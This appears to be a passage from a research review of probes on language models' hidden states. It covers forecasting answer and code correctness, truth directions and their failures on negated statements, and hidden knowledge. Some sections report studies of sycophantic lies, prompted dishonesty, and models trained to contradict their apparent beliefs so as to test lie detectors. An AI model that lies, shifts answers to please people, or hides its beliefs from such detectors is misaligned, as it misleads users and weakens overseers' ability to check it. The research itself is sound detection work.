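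The first few words of the reasoning can help predict whether the answer will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens, in replies that hadn't yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. A word-frequency classifier given the same text reached 0.64, but a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than that classifier did. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so these figures are uncertain.

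Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models and sent each problem to the model i with the highest value of

p(i) − λc(i)

where p(i) is the predicted chance of success, c(i) is the model's typical cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest model at about 70% lower cost. The benefit depends on having cheaper models that can solve many of the same problems.

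### Forecasting whether code will work

Programming is a convenient test because running the code shows whether it is right. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the tests for 40.1% of them. Di Cicco then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which attempts would pass.

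The average AUROC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of the problems into training and test sets. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training problems in each split, so this choice doesn't inflate the score.

Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers couldn't get more out of it. To check how much the probe relied on length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each number in the hidden state and subtracted it:

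h′(j) = h(j) − (a(j) + b(j)n)

Here h(j) is the j-th number in the hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and a(j) and b(j) come from the training problems. This removes everything in the hidden state that changes linearly with prompt length. The AUROC dropped only to 0.842, so the probe wasn't just measuring length.

But hard problems differ from easy ones in more than length. The 444 problems range from easy to hard, so a probe that recognised the difficulty level could score well without any information about this particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench, not far below the 0.67 to 0.91 of their probes. They predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's.

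Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens. Some attempts may have failed because they reached this limit, and the probe could have learned to recognise problems that need long answers. The result needs replication because it comes from one small model and about 89 test problems per split.

### Why code worked and word problems didn't

The biggest difference is that Di Cicco trained and tested on the same kind of problem, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on maths. Probes trained on maths did better, which suggests that this difference matters a lot. It isn't the whole explanation, though, because even directions trained on GSM8K were only 65% to 67% accurate on maths.

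The remaining gap may exist because failures on the programming problems are easier to predict than failures on GSM8K. After a failed first attempt, Qwen3-4B got up to four more tries with the error output in the prompt, yet it fixed only 20 of 266 programs. Most of its failures were therefore on problems it could not solve rather than chance mistakes, and such failures should be easier to predict from the prompt. GSM8K problems are all at school level, and when a model has to answer them without writing out its steps, the result may depend on small mistakes that are hard to predict.

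The kinds of failure also differ. A model usually gets a trivia question wrong because it lacks or can't recall a fact, and an unfamiliar name can be a sign of this. A word problem about clips sold in April and May contains nothing unfamiliar. Di Cicco's fitted probe also had an advantage over a plain mean difference. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Lugoloobi and colleagues had probes for both maths and code but didn't test either probe on the other subject.

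### Judging finished programs

Other researchers apply probes after the model has written the code, when the hidden state can reflect the mistakes in a particular program.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, gave two models finished programs and asked whether they were correct. They trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks, and then did the reverse. Predictors of correctness worked fairly well on the other benchmark, but mostly by recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. So even when the code is available, much of what transfers is information a probe could have found in the prompt.

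Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, directly studied the ranking of candidate programs. In earlier work, the best directions picked the correct program out of four candidates 41% to 63% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The new study varied the prompt, the hidden states used, and the method of building the directions, and no combination was best in every case.

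The researchers also suspected that the directions were picking up differences in style between right and wrong programs, so they made pairs of programs that differed only in a small bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On BigCodeBench, a direction built from these pairs separated them accurately but didn't help rank programs that models had written. The direction may have captured signs of artificial editing rather than of models' own mistakes.

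*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. Probes could distinguish passing from failing attempts, but not consistently better than the models' own confidence could. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states didn't reliably improve the code, while adding the opposite direction made it worse.

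### Looking for a signal that transfers

Poor transfer was already apparent in 2024, when Ji, Chen and colleagues published *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. They trained predictors for 15 types of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation, on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the last token of the request. The predictors were small neural networks, so they could pick up patterns that a linear probe can't.

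The researchers graded the answers with three automatic measures and labelled an answer good or bad only when all three agreed. The predictors were 84% accurate on average, though leaving out the ambiguous answers probably made the task easier. When the researchers directly prompted the model to state whether it could answer, it almost always output "yes".

A predictor trained on question answering was 73% accurate on new question-answering datasets and 65% accurate on translation. One trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering. When Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B, accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points on four types of task. Most of what the predictors used therefore wasn't specific to Llama 2.

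Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to improve transfer by changing the label. They trained linear probes to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, with no reference to whether they are correct. To make the labels, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

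H = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

If all ten answers mean "Paris", H is 0. If five mean Paris, three Rome and two Berlin, H is about 1.03. The researchers split the questions into high and low entropy and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states. This method needs no answer key, and no extra samples after training.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 from the end of the answer, and did only slightly worse from the end of the question. Some of the highest scores are misleading. The biomedical dataset BioASQ contains many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have only two possible answers. A probe could do well on BioASQ just by recognising them.

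The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were trained and tested on the same dataset. On new tasks, the entropy probes did better by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while a correctness probe may learn which topics in a dataset the model is good at. The main comparison used hidden states from the end of the answer, so it doesn't show that entropy probes have the same advantage before the first word.

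Even a perfect entropy probe would miss a model's most consistent errors, because ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy. These errors include many of the mistakes about familiar names that other probes also miss.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, change the input instead. They insert a few trainable lists of numbers among the input token embeddings, run the frozen model, and apply a linear probe to the resulting hidden state. They train the lists and the probe together. With M lists and hidden states of d numbers, there are Md + d + 1 values to train, or 12,289 when M is 5 and d is 2,048.

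The researchers tested three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and medical exam questions. The method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine cases, by up to 0.11, when it used states from the end of the answer. A version that used only the question also beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine cases, even though the ordinary probe had access to the answer. The method takes much longer to train, about 27 hours for the largest model on GSM8K.

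These results are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary probe. The inserted numbers act like a learned instruction, so they can make the model compute something it wouldn't have computed while answering. The method can give better forecasts without showing that the information was already in the original hidden state.

The new method didn't solve the transfer problem either. Mrykhin and Malykh trained both kinds of probe for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. The ordinary probe scored 0.51 to 0.57. The new one reached 0.63 on TriviaQA, but only 0.53 on the medical questions and 0.52 on GSM8K.

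## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Researchers also use probes to predict whether a statement is true. The model reads a statement, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and doesn't have to answer anything. The label depends only on facts about the world, so it is the same for every model.

The hidden state usually comes from the end of the statement, and in most experiments the prompt doesn't ask the model to judge anything. If one direction separated true statements from false ones on every topic, researchers could use it to check claims that have no answer key. They disagree about whether such a direction exists.

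### Three ways to train a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states for five subjects, then tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B and added a dataset about capitals. Their networks were 69% to 97% accurate on the subject left out. Accuracy was highest on the capitals dataset, which overlaps heavily with the one about cities.

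Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that needs no labels. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. It adds 0.25 to the loss for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Because the loss favours extreme outputs, we can't read them as the model's degree of confidence. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers have to settle that afterwards.

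According to Levinstein and Herrmann, CCS was often more than 80% accurate in the original experiments and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. It reached 84.8% on the best model but just 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as today's chat models.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled examples and proposed the mass-mean probe. Its direction θ is the difference of means between true and false statements. For new statements from the training dataset, they correct for the spread of the data:

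p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here x is the hidden state minus the overall average, σ is the logistic function, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the hidden state's numbers vary together within each class. On a different dataset, they leave out Σ⁻¹ and use the plain difference.

*The Geometry of Truth* uses simple statements so that the models almost certainly know whether they are true. One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in, another about what Spanish words mean, and others about which of two numbers is larger. With LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on the number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Because the two topics have almost nothing in common, this result is some of the best evidence for a general truth direction.

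True statements tend to be more probable as text than false ones, so a truth probe might only measure probability. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. The truth probes must therefore have used something other than probability.

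### The negation problem

To test whether their own networks had learned truth, Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to statements about science, so "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the networks' accuracy at three late layers of LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers in total.

| Layer | Science statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
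|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A network that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated statements right, so these networks only partly ignored it. For the last column, the training data included the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy was still close to chance. But the training data also included about 16,000 other statements, few of them negated, so a rule that worked only on statements without "not" would still have fit most of the data.

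CCS also failed. The researchers trained it on the same kind of sentence pairs, and it reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmed statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which is enough for a low loss because exactly one statement in every pair is negated. Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately to prevent this, but that didn't work here.

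### How a probe can come out inverted

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false whether or not a statement is negated. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but it reverses when the statement contains a negation. The part of the hidden state that depends on truth is then

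τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Then "Berlin is the capital of Germany" (true, affirmed) is at (1, 2), and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" (false, negated) is at (−1, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmed statements subtracts the average for false statements, (−1, −2), from the average for true ones, (1, 2), which gives w = (2, 4). With w scaled to unit length, the two sentences score 2.24 and 1.34, so the probe classifies both as true. It would also classify "Berlin is not the capital of France" as false, because that sentence is at (1, −2) and scores −1.34. The probe therefore misclassifies every negated statement, even though it is right about every affirmed one.

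The outcome depends on which direction is longer. For a probe trained on affirmed statements, the score of a negated statement is proportional to

τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P in the example is only (0, 0.5), the false Berlin sentence scores −0.67 and the probe correctly calls it false.

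t_P probably measures whether two things are closely associated. "Berlin" and "Germany" are closely associated whether or not there is a "not" between them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested close association as a feature that matches truth in affirmed statements and falsehood in negated ones.

Training on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements cancels t_P from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates both t_G and t_P. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies that a model told in conversation. Logistic regression reached 79% on those lies and CCS 73%. In the same summary, Bürger says t_G might be a combination of other features rather than a basic one. If so, it could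 fail on untested kinds of text.

### Negation across layers and models

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for the inversion at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained logistic regression probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, these probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

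The two directions change across layers as the formula would predict. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmed and negated city statements were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture from Bürger and colleagues, who studied layer 12, describes a transition rather than a permanent arrangement.

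The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the results, because Levinstein and Herrmann found below-chance accuracy in the last layers of LLaMA 30B. The model seems to matter too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

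| Models (base and chat versions) | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 for the base version, 6 for the chat version |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failure on negated statements comes from the model rather than the probe. The differences between kinds of probe became negligible in the more capable models, which supports these conclusions. But an AUROC of 0.5 is a very low threshold, since a probe scoring 0.51 would pass and be useless in practice.

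The choice of layer may also have affected the count. They used a single layer for each model, which for Llama 3.1 8B was layer 12 in the base version and 13 in the chat version. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at about that depth, so the probes might have passed on all six topics a few layers later. Nobody has yet compared all these models layer by layer, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from capability.

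Bao and colleagues also showed that a probe can't by itself create the signal that separates true statements from false ones. When they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones, probes for statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

### One truth direction or many?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models have several unrelated truth directions. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and maths. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was right.

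In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions included TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge tasks whose directions had a similarity above 0.7. Sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty that sets many of their weights to zero, also differed between tasks. For most pairs, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used from the hidden state. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks.

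But these probes predict whether a model's own answer is right, rather than whether a supplied statement is true, so they may mostly recognise hard questions. The signs that a biology question is hard may not help with arithmetic, even if the model represents the truth of simple statements the same way in every subject. This is also a plausible reason why a correctness direction learned from trivia fails on maths problems.

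A low cosine similarity is weak evidence here too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that most of their probe directions had a cosine similarity near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. They propose weighting the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

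cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Suppose hidden states have variance 100 along one dimension and 0.01 along another. Two probes with directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but they would rank statements in almost the same order because the second dimension barely affects their scores. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a cosine of 0.98.

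The weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The weighted cosine's high R² is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another whose scores closely match it must also do well. The result shows that ordinary angles can mislead, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree. It also doesn't invalidate the finding by Azizian and colleagues, who measured failed transfer directly.

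### Ordinary truths and unusual lies

Ying and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction (such as "Peter Pan can fly") and ethical judgements. For all but the ethical judgements, they placed the statement in Llama-3.3-70B's reply to a request for a fact, then averaged the hidden states over the reply. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

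They also built two sets of lies. The first set was sycophantic lies. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time. For the second set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies, because those broke the instruction, and false statements as honest.

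Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds scored only about 0.55 on these two sets. A probe trained on the second set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. That probe had learned to label true statements as lies, so reversing its output gives a score of about 0.72. The low score suggests that it was partly tracking ordinary truth with the labels swapped. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary probes should then have scored well below 0.5 on the second set. The instruction to be dishonest probably also changed the hidden states.

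Chat training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Scores dropped similarly in smaller Llama models, but in two Qwen models the directions moved apart only under a stricter limit on the size of the probe's weights.

A single probe trained on all the sets together worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though training on one set doesn't find it. They then trained probes repeatedly, removing each direction from the hidden states before fitting the next. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the set. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked on a single kind of truth and were near chance on the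 rest. They use the word "spectrum" to describe this mix of general, specific and partly shared directions in the same model.

A joint probe can succeed even if the model has no general truth feature. If truth has a separate direction in each of five domains, a probe that adds up all five directions can work in every domain. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Adding up the separately trained weights worked about as well. They interpret these results as evidence for unrelated directions.

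Experiments that change the hidden states give some support to that interpretation. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses just the specific ones. But the effects are only about 5% to 7% of the ratio, and the general direction also included sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions.

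The number of training datasets may also explain some of the disagreement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on a single dataset transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 made them transfer robustly. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks, which may have been too few.

### When checking a statement takes several steps

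A truth direction learned from simple facts can fail on harder statements about the same topic. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that required the same knowledge about cities in a more complex form, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on single facts worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but mostly failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The hidden states therefore carried information about whether the count was right, but the probe trained on shorter lists couldn't use it.

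Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes worked well on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but even a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Equations with more operations are also longer, and the researchers note that they can't rule out an effect of length. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

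The direction also depends on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact gave a direction nearly at right angles to the one from the bare statement. Given what Ying and colleagues found about angles, this may exaggerate the difference, but transfer between the two prompts also dropped sharply at some layers. However, asking the question made arithmetic probes work better on facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without the question but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The question may make the model compute a judgement that it can represent in the same way for both kinds of statement.

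Most of these findings are compatible. By the middle layers, larger models seem to represent truth in largely the same way across short, familiar statements. This shared representation doesn't extend reliably to statements that take several steps to check, replies shaped by social pressure, or the correctness of a model's own answers. Researchers still disagree about whether a probe that works across all of these cases has found one feature or a useful sum of several.

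### What a truth score says about knowledge

A truth probe can only classify a statement it is given, so it can't predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A model might recognise "Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony" as true and still name somebody else when asked who won, because recognising an answer is often easier than recalling it.

The probe also has no separate category for statements the model knows nothing about. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes only on easy statements, so we can't tell from their results how to interpret the score of an obscure one. A score near the midpoint could mean that the model doesn't know the fact or that the statement is unlike the probe's training data, and even a high score could be a lucky guess.

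Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. Researchers need training statements that they can label with certainty, and these are usually also widely believed and easy to verify, so both kinds of probe would do equally well on them. CCS doesn't avoid this problem, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed also sums to 1 with the probability that it isn't. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate truth from such alternatives.

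If a model has learned a common misconception, a probe for what the model represents as true should classify the misconception as true, while a probe for what is actually true should classify it as false. Researchers score probes against the facts, so they would mark the first probe wrong even though it read the model accurately.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a representation of truth must carry information about truth, be used by the model, and be capable of being wrong. They compare a probe to an investor whose uncle always gives bad stock tips. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the tips, but the forecasts don't show what the uncle believes.

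Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use their truth directions. They showed LLaMA-2-13B a Spanish translation and asked whether it was true or false, then shifted the hidden states at the end of the statement along the probe's direction. They measured the effect as

(D′_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and D′ is the same difference after the shift. A value of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. A mass-mean direction from affirmed and negated city statements scored 0.85, and logistic regression scored 0.33. So the model's judgement does depend on something along the mass-mean direction.

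It is less clear that the direction represents truth. A mass-mean direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70. For translations, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a shift towards "probable" could produce nearly the same answers as a shift towards "true". Repeating the test on negated statements, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would be more informative.

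In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they appear to believe, and used their written reasoning to check those beliefs. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities got better at catching lies requested in a prompt as models became more capable, but did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

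A model may answer incorrectly even when a probe of its internal activations is accurate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own judgements of affirmed and negated statements in six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models judged negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected this.

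## Whether hidden states hold more than the output probabilities show

Several of the probes described so far detected an error that the model still made. Researchers often describe such results by saying that models know more than they show. This can mean that a probe does better than the model's answers, or that it also does better than the output probabilities behind them. If the probe outperforms only the answers, the information isn't really hidden, because anyone who can see the probabilities can recover it by using a different method to choose an answer from them.

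The model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information as the probabilities. Researchers disagree about how much more a simple probe can read from the hidden states.

### Correct answers that the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues compared their probe at the exact answer tokens with two scores based on the model's output, P(True) and the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

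| Model | Task | Lowest logit | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Maths problems | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Maths problems | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The probe did best in every row, but on trivia it beat the lowest-logit score by only 0.04 for Llama. It was also trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the other two scores required no training. On other datasets, probes rarely did better than the logit score, except between tasks that need similar skills. The researchers concluded that earlier evidence of transfer may have come from information also available in the logits.

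In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 30 answers to the same question and selected the answer the probe scored highest. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe gave its highest score to Blaenavon, the correct answer.

On trivia questions like this one, where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer but gives the right answer at least once, the probe picked a right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pick. The gain was smaller across all the trivia questions. The model's greedy answer was right 63% of the time, the most common answer 67%, and the probe's choice 71%. In the base version of the model, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the greedy answer.

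These results show that a probe can sometimes find a right answer that the model rarely gives. But the researchers didn't try picking answers by their output probability or P(True), so we can't tell from this experiment whether the information was also missing from the output probabilities.

### Ranking a thousand answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made that comparison, starting from a definition of knowledge. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. A model's knowledge according to some score is then

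K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, which asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 64% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, so they added it to the sample. Another language model graded the answers.

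The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can answer, which doesn't help rank answers to the same question.

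One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's scores for six answers were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
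| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties not counted as correct. The generation probability orders three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), P(True) orders five (K = 0.625), and the probe orders all eight (K = 1). The probe still gives every answer a probability below 0.5, because K measures only the order of the scores and can be 1 even when no score is high enough to act on.

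The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. It beat the best output-based score, which was always P(True), by an average of 40% in relative terms. That would be the difference between a K of 0.60 and one of 0.84, for example. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

A probe can't raise K by recognising easy questions, because K only compares answers to the same question. K is therefore stronger evidence than an AUROC computed across questions. However, the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while P(True) got no examples. That training may explain some of the gap.

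For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express. But these correct answers were added from a database, and any difference in wording from the model's own answers might have made them easier to pick out.

The practical gain was modest. Picking the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Picking the most probable answer gave 22.3%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3. This can happen because K counts every pair equally, including pairs in which neither answer would rank first.

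### A model that answers YES to everything

A model can also rank answers well but choose badly if it turns its scores into a choice in the wrong way. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found signs of this when they compared probes with the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. The researchers attributed this largely to better calibration on uncertain answers. On two of the datasets, the probe's and the model's high-confidence answers rarely conflicted. Training GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions made its direct answers more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

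Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced such a gap to its source. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. The problems use 30 logical structures, each in 20 subject areas. Every problem appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a conclusion changed by a single edit, such as an added "not", which makes 1,200 items.

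The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a linear probe on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

The logit margin between YES and NO makes this a less clear case of hidden knowledge. Measuring it takes no training or access to hidden states, and its AUROC was 0.887, so the model tended to favor YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The model never answered NO because the margin was above zero for every item, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

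The repair is to compare the margin with a fitted threshold instead of zero:

answer YES if z(YES) − z(NO) > τ

With τ at about 2.93, an item with a margin of 3.5 still gets a YES, but one with a margin of 2.5 gets a NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

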